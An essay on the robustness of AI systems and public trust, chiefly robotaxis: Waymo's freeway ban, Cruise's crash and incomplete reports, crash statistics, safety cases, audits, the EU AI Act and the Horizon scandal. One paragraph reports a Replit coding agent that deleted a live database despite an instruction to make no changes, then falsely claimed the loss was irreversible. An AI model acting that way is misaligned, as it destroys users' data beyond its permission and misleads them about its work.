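Sceptics about surveys object that what people say about trust is a poor guide to what they do. Plenty of evidence supports them, including the students who doubted they would follow an AI adviser in real life just after most of them had followed it. The objection is strongest against general questions. Ajzen and Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts an action well only if both concern the same thing. Whether someone trusts a particular taxi, on a particular route and in particular weather, should therefore predict whether they get in much better than their answer to "Do you trust AI?" predicts whether they will ask a chatbot for a recipe tonight.

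People can also misreport their own behaviour. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports a study by the car-market firm Cox Automotive in which 18 percent of Americans said they had used a robotaxi, against Pew's 5 percent and Batur and Pendyala's 7 percent for rides in any driverless car. Eighteen percent of adults is nearly 50 million people. Waymo gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), and at that rate it would take almost two years to carry that many people once each. Some of Cox's respondents may have been thinking of another kind of vehicle. At work, people may instead underreport their use, since over half of the employees in the Melbourne survey avoid revealing when they use AI.

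National polls can also miss adoption by a small group. If Waymo's regular customers each take two rides a week, 250,000 of them would account for 500,000 rides a week but make up only about one in a thousand American adults. The company could double its business without changing national polls by one percentage point.

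## How failures in service lead authorities and companies to withdraw systems

A service can also lose users who still want to use it. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in its other markets the same day. Passengers in Phoenix therefore lost these rides even if they still trusted the cars.

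Such withdrawals tend to follow a sequence. A system fails, and a video, a complaint or the company's own report brings the failure to somebody who can restrict the system, such as a regulator, a city, an insurer or the company itself. They investigate and impose limits, the company pays for repairs and loses business, and then it either returns or gives up. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that California gives the power to restrict driverless cars to state agencies, which frustrates some politicians who want local control. Before a company tests driverless cars, the state also requires it to show that it could pay $5 million in damages, so a small company that could not find an insurer might never get onto the road.

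Regulators often act on failures that passengers almost never experience. Waymo's cars had 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. At half a million rides a week, that is about one incident in 260,000 rides, so a commuter who took 200 rides a year could expect one about every 1,300 years. An agency that collects reports from the whole fleet can see all 11 within weeks. The claim that people will not trust or adopt a system that isn't robust could therefore be true of adoption even where it is false of trust, because the authorities may stop a service that its passengers would happily keep using.

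### The Cruise crash

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). It braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, injuring her seriously.

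Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and published a summary of the results. The car had tracked both the woman and the other vehicle correctly before the collision. Afterwards it misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not register that it was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over is often a good response to trouble, as it would have been for many of the Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout, but here it was dangerous because the rule worked only if the car had correctly identified what it had hit.

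By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, interviewed 88 employees and contractors. It found that staff had planned to show officials a 45-second video and let the "video speak for itself". In three meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company kept giving journalists an incomplete account because its leaders were preoccupied with showing that the human driver had caused the accident.

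The regulator's account is harsher. In its suspension order, California DMV (2023) states that the footage its officials saw ended when the car first stopped. They learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run a driverless service and to test without a driver, though Cruise could still test with a person behind the wheel. Cruise then paused all its driving nationwide.

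Cruise also had to file a written report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA required details of what happened after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, but in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million over its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K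 for submitting a false report*.

### The fault and the silence

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits both for how the car drove and for Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover. It argued that the pullover had increased the risk of further injury and that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely to such incidents. It also argued that the omission had hindered its evaluation of the cars. Its regulations allow a suspension on either ground, so in principle it could have suspended the permits over the crash alone.

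Quinn Emanuel mainly blamed Cruise's silence for the suspension, which it called the result of a "self-inflicted wound" by certain senior leaders and employees. This is plausible, but the firm was not neutral. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, points out that its clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Blaming a few managers also suited a company that wanted to put the same technology back on the road.

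The DMV discovered the dragging and the omission together, so the timing of the suspension does not show how much each contributed. The recovery is more informative, because Cruise apparently repaired its software much faster than its standing with regulators. It filed a recall for its updated software in November 2023, within two months of the crash, but its cars had still not returned by mid-February 2024, according to CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024). By then its chief executive, two other senior executives and nine more people had left, and five state and federal agencies had opened investigations or inquiries.

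An omission also makes a company's other reports less useful. Regulators see more of a fleet's behaviour than passengers do, but much of their information comes from the company. Suppose a company reports ten serious incidents in a year. A regulator that believes the company reports everything will estimate that there were ten. If it then discovers one concealed incident and suspects that the company reports only half, its estimate rises to 20, although the cars have not changed.

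Waymo's first recall is a useful comparison. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, two of its cars, a few minutes apart, hit the same pickup, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. Both cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. This shared error was a small correlated failure, but it also meant that one software update could repair the whole fleet. Waymo told the police the same day and NHTSA four days later, and had updated all its cars by 12 January, according to *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes* (Gilboy, 2024). Waymo kept its permits. However, both cars were empty and nobody was hurt, so the case doesn't show how a regulator would have treated an honest company whose car had dragged a pedestrian.

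### The end of Cruise

GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market, and did not mention the crash. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), and expected the restructuring to cut its spending by over $1 billion a year.

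The two fines came to $2 million, which GM expected to save in less than 18 hours. The delay probably cost far more, because GM kept paying for a taxi business with no driverless taxis on the road during the almost 14 months between the suspension and its decision. Cruise's rival Waymo grew during those months and was giving about 50,000 rides a week by May 2024. GM's complaint about competition may therefore be partly a result of the crash.

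But GM might have closed Cruise anyway, because the business was losing money and GM was scaling back its plans for electric cars. Blaming the crash alone would require evidence that GM had been willing to keep spending before October 2023 and changed its mind because of what followed. GM's internal discussions might show whether this happened, but Quinn Emanuel's report left them out.

### Waymo's year on the freeways

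Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews or police had closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which includes Waymo's own chronology, covers the spring incidents. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report in Tiền Phong, covers the autumn incidents, based on later filings.

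| 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Stopped freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software |
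| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Narrowed the cars' freeway use on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

Waymo designed the June update to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July, but by October cars were entering closed lanes again. Perhaps a repair based on the April and May incidents did not cover enough of the ways a crew can close a lane. That would be another case of distribution shift, between the failures engineers studied and those that came later.

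The most conspicuous failure came on 6 November, when the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris. A Waymo car tried to get past the patrol cars, and several officers had to block it. A video of this drew more than 3.3 million views, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). It is unclear how much the publicity mattered. The DMV based its finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" on Waymo cars' repeated entries into construction zones where people were working. It also noted that the entries had continued after Waymo's corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

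On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned the closed lanes and had no permanent remedy yet, so the cars stayed off the freeways. The other concerned a crash in May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, but when passing vehicles hid the officer from its sensors, it drove on and collided with another car. Waymo had finished updating the fleet for this fault on 6 November.

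The freeway pause reduces the range of conditions in which the cars have to work, but it does not make them more robust. Waymo did the same in the spring, after cars drove into flooded streets, by tightening its limits on driving in bad weather while it developed a remedy. This is a sensible way to manage a fragile system in the short term, though it means longer routes for passengers.

### Why one company closed and the other kept growing

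Waymo's service on city streets continued. In December 2026, a few weeks after the freeway ban, it opened accounts for teenagers in six more cities, according to *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News). It now operates in 15 markets and gives over half a million paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024.

The difference in harm is the simplest explanation. Cruise's car seriously injured a woman, while Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents. That may have been partly luck, because a car that drives at speed past cones endangers the workers behind them.

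The companies also differed in how openly they reported failures. Waymo described its failures in its recall filings, including those that occurred after it had taken precautions. Baron reports that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies are open about safety. Cruise's fate suggests that secrecy harms a company, but it does not show that the public would forgive a death if the company were open. However, Waymo has not always been open, and it declined to tell San Francisco how long its cars had blocked traffic during the blackout.

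In April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that let it impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet. In 2023 it had suspended Cruise's entire driverless service, after earlier asking the company to halve its fleet following a crash with a fire engine, according to InsideEVs. Even with the newer rules, the DMV might not have wanted a partial ban for Cruise. Such a ban depends on knowing where the danger lies, which is difficult if the regulator no longer believes the company's reports.

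Waymo also had a large business to rely on and a parent company, Alphabet, that kept funding it. Two companies with several differences between them are too few to show exactly how much each difference contributed. Cruise probably lost its permits mainly because of the injury and the concealment, and it probably never came back mainly for financial reasons.

### Separating a failure from price, politics and jobs

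Waymo first paused freeway rides in May and began bringing them back in late July. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to show that Californians took about 315,000 rides a week in June, 288,000 in July and August, and 357,000 in September. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with the pause, but the pause also covered all of June, so it does not explain why rides fell a further 9 percent after that. The September recovery could be due to the return of freeway rides or to the large expansion of Waymo's territory that the state approved in mid-August.

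Even if the pause did cause a drop in rides, passengers did not necessarily trust the cars less. Without freeways, a trip across Los Angeles takes longer and may compare badly with Uber on price. Comparing cities would be a better test, because Waymo offers no freeway rides in Denver, Dallas or Las Vegas, so the November ban removed no routes there. If rides fall by 12 percent in the freeway cities and by 2 percent in the others, most of the loss comes from the missing routes. If they fall by 12 percent everywhere, passengers may have lost confidence, though analysts would still have to rule out a seasonal dip or a rival's price cut.

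The influence of politics is harder to separate from that of the failures. The Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, have demanded that California revoke Waymo's licence, citing a "growing list of red flags", according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. The incidents are real, but Cuthbertson (2024), in *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall*, reports that taxi unions already opposed robotaxis in early 2024 because of jobs. An opponent who makes the same demands whether or not the cars fail is probably not responding to the failures. The DMV has promised to review the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Keeping the ban despite good evidence of this would similarly suggest another motive.

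Some serious failures do little to slow a system's deployment. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because its cars were passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations that NHTSA is now investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo kept expanding throughout this period.

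Tesla is a stronger case because it resisted its regulator for years. Gilboy describes its fight with NHTSA over lax monitoring of drivers using its driver-assistance features, which played a role in 11 crashes with stationary emergency vehicles. Tesla eventually updated nearly every car it had built, but it never had to stop selling them. This is partly because a driver-assistance feature leaves a human in charge and needs no permit like the one Cruise held, so California had nothing similar to suspend. Whether a lack of robustness reduces adoption therefore depends partly on whether anyone has the power to withdraw the system.

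### Companies and their AI agents

For most business software, the company using it can withdraw it, or refuse it before any customer sees it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of how organisations use AI agents, draws on 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents in production or pilot use, and on 20 case studies. Reliability was the developers' greatest difficulty, and they dealt with it by supervising agents closely. Sixty-eight percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Small error rates add up over long tasks, so close supervision lets a company use an agent that it could not leave alone.

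*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) draws on interviews and survey answers collected between February and May 2026 from people who build agents that write and repair software. It identifies six challenges, two of which closely match the testing problems described earlier. Builders could not rely on their evaluations to show whether an agent had improved, and an agent that worked well could become unstable when the underlying model changed. The other challenges included trade-offs over safety and "comprehension debt", which builds up when developers no longer understand the code that agents have written.

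The first study drew its respondents from agent-building events and professional networks, and the second interviewed only people who build agents, most of them at large technology companies. Both show what makes agents hard to deploy, but a company that considered an agent and decided against it would hardly appear in either. Such a company could just as easily have been put off by cost or a lack of useful tasks as by poor reliability.

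In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. This limits the damage an agent can do but does not make it better at following instructions. Replit's business did not suffer visibly, and about two months later investors valued it at $3 billion.

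In June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees that it would end its test of automated drive-through ordering by 26 July. The system, built with IBM, had been on trial since 2021 and eventually reached more than 100 drive-throughs. Customers had posted videos of absurd orders, and people familiar with the technology told reporters that it had trouble with different accents and dialects, which is a lack of robustness. McDonald's did not publicly blame accuracy, and it said that it still expected to use voice ordering in future. Cost may have mattered as much as the errors. If a restaurant takes 600 orders a day and the system gets 85 percent of them right, staff must correct 90. Someone still has to listen all day to catch the mistakes, so the restaurant saves little on wages.

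## How robustness can be shown to people who cannot test it

When an AI system takes a drive-through order, the customer can check at the window whether it is right. A patient whose hospital uses a diagnostic model, or a pedestrian about to cross in front of a driverless taxi, cannot test the system this way. They have to rely on what other people report about it, and often those people built it or sell it.

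The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trying to raise public trust is the wrong response. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says the aim should be trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused". The savers who gave money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff would have been better off with less trust. In an earlier lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill (2009) points out that polls record attitudes to whole types of institution, and that these attitudes need not follow evidence. People who distrust bank managers in general may have good reasons to trust their own. Popularity is no guide either, since 50,000 people who buy the same biscuits can all be wrong about them. By the same reasoning, half a million rides a week show only that Waymo is popular.

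O'Neill argues that audits and other systems of accountability should penalize untrustworthy behavior and give people who are not experts evidence they can use. A system can do the first without the second. For example, patients who sign consent forms they cannot understand may trust a good doctor less than if they had heard a short, honest account of the operation.

O'Neill also notes that polls have generally reported falling trust over the decades in which accountability has grown. This is weak evidence, because she calls such polls a distraction, and trust might have fallen further without the audits. But the two jobs differ regardless of what the polls show.

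### What a clean record proves

The simplest evidence about a system is a count of its failures. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot makes $n$ independent trips without a failure, and the true chance of failure on each trip is $p$. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, the record would be a remarkable piece of luck, and statisticians commonly rule out any value of $p$ that would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies:

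$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so:

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After the robot has made 300 trips without a failure, the nurse can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 percent of trips. A commuter who has taken 200 taxi rides without a problem can conclude only that fewer than about 1.5 percent of rides go wrong, which still allows three bad rides a year.

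It takes an enormous number of trials to show that a rare event is rare. The research organisation RAND made this point about driverless cars in 2016. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet that had killed nobody could show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher after:

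$$n\approx\frac{3}{1.09/100{,}000{,}000}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Smith (2018), a NASA engineer, quoted these figures to other safety specialists in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, the week an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5 percent chance of driving that far without one. If one person died, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to show with the same confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. RAND gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, so after about 4 million miles, a fleet with none could show that its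 injury rate was no higher than theirs.

### Waymo's record, counted twice

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had about 180 crashes in which anyone was injured, whoever was at fault. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance in the same areas, so its cars had 82 percent fewer. Its cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers.

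The distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that doesn't settle the question of deaths. RAND assumed a record with no deaths and used a national rate that includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

Waymo's own researchers did this counting, using crash reports that the company must file with the federal regulator. They published their method in peer-reviewed journals and put the data online for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made a separate count. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

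| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Source of the mileage | Waymo | Waymo |
| Allowance for crashes that people don't report | Adds an estimate to the human total | Removes minor crashes from Waymo's total |
| Fewer injury crashes, all cities | 82% | 81% |
| Fewer injury crashes, San Francisco | 90% | 76% |

The institute's study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), began with 1,692 federal records from several companies. Removing duplicates, incidents on private land and other irrelevant cases left 736 crashes. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Only 14 of those 64 involved a known injury, so the 81 percent could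 plausibly be anything from 68 to 89 percent.

The two overall figures agree closely partly by coincidence. In San Francisco, human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles by the institute's count and 6.71 by Waymo's. The institute uses police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo raises the police figure because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, and it gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be more dangerous. Both choices are defensible. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

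The comparison may also favor Waymo because about half of its cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Eighty-one percent of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent for cars with passengers. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82 percent. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below that average does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

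The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets is still strong, because no plausible correction would remove so large a gap. That evidence does not cover other companies. The institute could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Amazon's Zoox because neither published its mileage, and Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Tesla's robotaxis crashed more often than human drivers during their launch in Austin.

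It also provides little information about the failures that got Waymo into trouble. Both comparisons exclude freeways, where California later found an imminent hazard, and cover cities with almost no snow. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so a taxi that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes is not counted.

### Old software and single bad evenings

The $3/n$ rule assumes that all $n$ trials tested the same system, but companies keep changing their software. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles between major updates and nobody dies. Those miles show only that the current version causes fewer than 15 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 14 times the human rate. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, and explains correctly that dividing them up would leave too little data for firm conclusions. The 82 percent therefore describes an average of past versions.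 The institute's figures, published in July 2026, describe cars from 2024 and earlier.

Some of the evidence about a system remains valid after an update. If engineers change only how a car treats dark traffic lights, its record with cyclists probably still holds. How much carries over depends on what changed, and in software that learns from data, changing one part can affect others. Engineers can check by running the new version through recorded or reconstructed situations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and reports that in simulation its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Such tests cover only situations that somebody has already recorded.

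Users also need to hear about changes that affect them. Ferrario and Hatherley think announcing every update would be nearly as bad as announcing none, because a doctor in an emergency will not read technical notes. They propose setting thresholds in advance, so that small changes are recorded and users are told when a change is big enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. For a diagnostic model, the threshold might be a drop of two percentage points in accuracy for any group of patients.

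Mileage is even less informative about an event that hits the whole fleet at once. Eight hundred taxis in the same blackout count as one trial, because the failure stops them together. Time is a better measure. If a fleet-wide failure is equally likely on any day, a year without one shows only that such failures happen less than about three times a year. Doubling the fleet would double the miles driven in that year, but the company would still have only one year of evidence. Collecting enough evidence this way would take decades, so the company has to look for these failures on purpose, by cutting the network in a test or flooding its remote staff with requests.

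### Safety cases

A count of miles cannot cover everything, so engineers in fields such as aviation, rail and nuclear power also write *safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

A robotaxi company might claim that its cars will not block junctions in a blackout. This depends on three smaller claims: the cars recognise traffic lights that have lost power, they ask for help only when they need it, and staff can answer within 30 seconds even if every car asks at once. Road tests could support the first claim and simulations the second. If the company has never tested the third, anyone who reads the argument can see the gap, which they could not see from a total of 271 million miles.

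In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña (2026), describes how the company uses its safety case. Twelve teams assess the cars by different methods, a committee of senior managers combines their findings, and a board of three executives decides. Every software update goes through this review before release. The testing firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme and confirmed that it follows industry standards. That is useful, but a safety case can be properly structured and still rest on a false premise. Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones two months after the testimony, and again in May and October.

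The people who make the final decision also work for the company, and the public sees only a summary of their reasons. Waymo wants Congress to require a safety case from every manufacturer. If the documents stayed private, such a law would serve O'Neill's first purpose better than her second.

### Reports, audits and residents

Incident reports are useful because companies that obey the rules cannot choose which failures to mention. American companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal regulator, but they don't have to report how far the vehicles drove. Without the mileage, readers cannot tell whether ten crashes happened over a million miles or 50 million. Companies can also black out parts of their descriptions, and the institute's researchers found some that were blacked out entirely. The researchers want the regulator to require monthly mileage and a standard form.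 Waymo, which already publishes its mileage, has asked Congress for a national database of crashes and miles.

An audit goes further than a report because someone outside the company judges whether the evidence is good enough. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, argue that an audit needs a specific claim, such as "accuracy stays above 90 percent in fog of this density", because robustness to fog is not evidence of robustness to noise. They distinguish three kinds of access an auditor can have. Black-box access only lets the auditor query the system and see its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers related documents, code and internal test results.

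An auditor with black-box access to a customer-service chatbot can check whether rewording a request changes the outcome, but would need the company's documents to learn that it replaced the underlying model last week or that an internal test had already found the problem. Owotogbe and colleagues drew up 43 requirements for robustness audits from earlier research and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. Eighty-one percent of the ratings were favourable, and the practitioners' comments led to another requirement covering components bought from other companies. Nobody has yet tested whether audits that meet these requirements catch more failures.

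Two AI companies have recently begun letting outside evaluators work more like insiders. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The company can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI described its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

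Resident evaluators can see what a visiting auditor would miss, such as a failure during internal use that never became a formal report. Cruise's video presentation would have been less likely to mislead anyone if an outsider had been among the more than 100 people who knew about the dragging. However, METR has less power than a bank examiner, who works for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can only publish. The companies also chose their evaluators and set the terms, and nothing obliges their competitors to let evaluators in.

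Most people will never read these evaluators' reports, but they could still benefit from a plain public statement of what the evaluators looked at, what the company would not show them and whether they found anything that should worry a user. A reader who cannot judge the tests can at least ask whether the person making the statement would lose anything by being wrong.

### What European law will require

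Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes robustness a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public service. These systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider who breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

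The article does not define "appropriate", and it leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), found shortcomings in these provisions and hoped that technical standards would fill some of the gaps. Another article requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of robustness its maker has tested. Those instructions go to the employer or agency that uses the system, so a rejected job applicant may never see them.

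These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the old deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027.
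- AI built into products that already have their own European safety rules must comply from 2 August 2028.

The amendment moved machinery, including many robots, out of the Act's full high-risk regime. The Commission must write the same requirements into the machinery regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Driverless cars were already outside the regime because the Act leaves them to vehicle approval law.

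Under the Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification" that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many smaller updates do not meet this threshold but can still change how much users should rely on the system.

### The Horizon convictions

The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when people have to accept a computer's figures and cannot test them. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches were mostly self-employed, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, many paid it out of their savings. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon's figures.

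The Post Office insisted for years that its Horizon accounting system was robust. In December 2019, after hundreds of sub-postmasters had sued, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that Horizon's errors had caused shortfalls and that its first version was "not remotely robust".

Courts had believed Horizon partly because they presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Before April 2000, prosecutors in England who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament abolished that requirement just as Horizon was spreading through the branches.

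In theory, a defendant could rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed the system at her trial in 2010, but her defence did not receive all the information it asked for about the system's errors. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Many sub-postmasters who rang the Post Office's helpline recalled being told that nobody else had the problem, and they could not find out from a single branch that this was false.

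Horizon did not have to be wrong often to do this. Suppose 12,000 branches each balance their accounts once a week, and the system invents a serious shortfall one time in 10,000. It is then right 99.99 percent of the time, but it produces about 62 false shortfalls a year. If about 62 sub-postmasters a year really do steal, half of the people the system accuses are innocent. A court that hears only that the computer is nearly always right will convict them all. (These rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones.)

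The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, largely because the Post Office had not investigated Horizon's reliability properly or disclosed what it knew. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland did the same for its own.

Despite this, the presumption was still the law in England and Wales in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change it. The call closed that April. The ministry did not want to make prosecutors prove that every phone and camera had worked, and suggested that any change exclude material that a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. A narrower rule could require anyone relying on a system like Horizon to first hand over its list of known faults, which Misra's lawyers could then have shown the jury.
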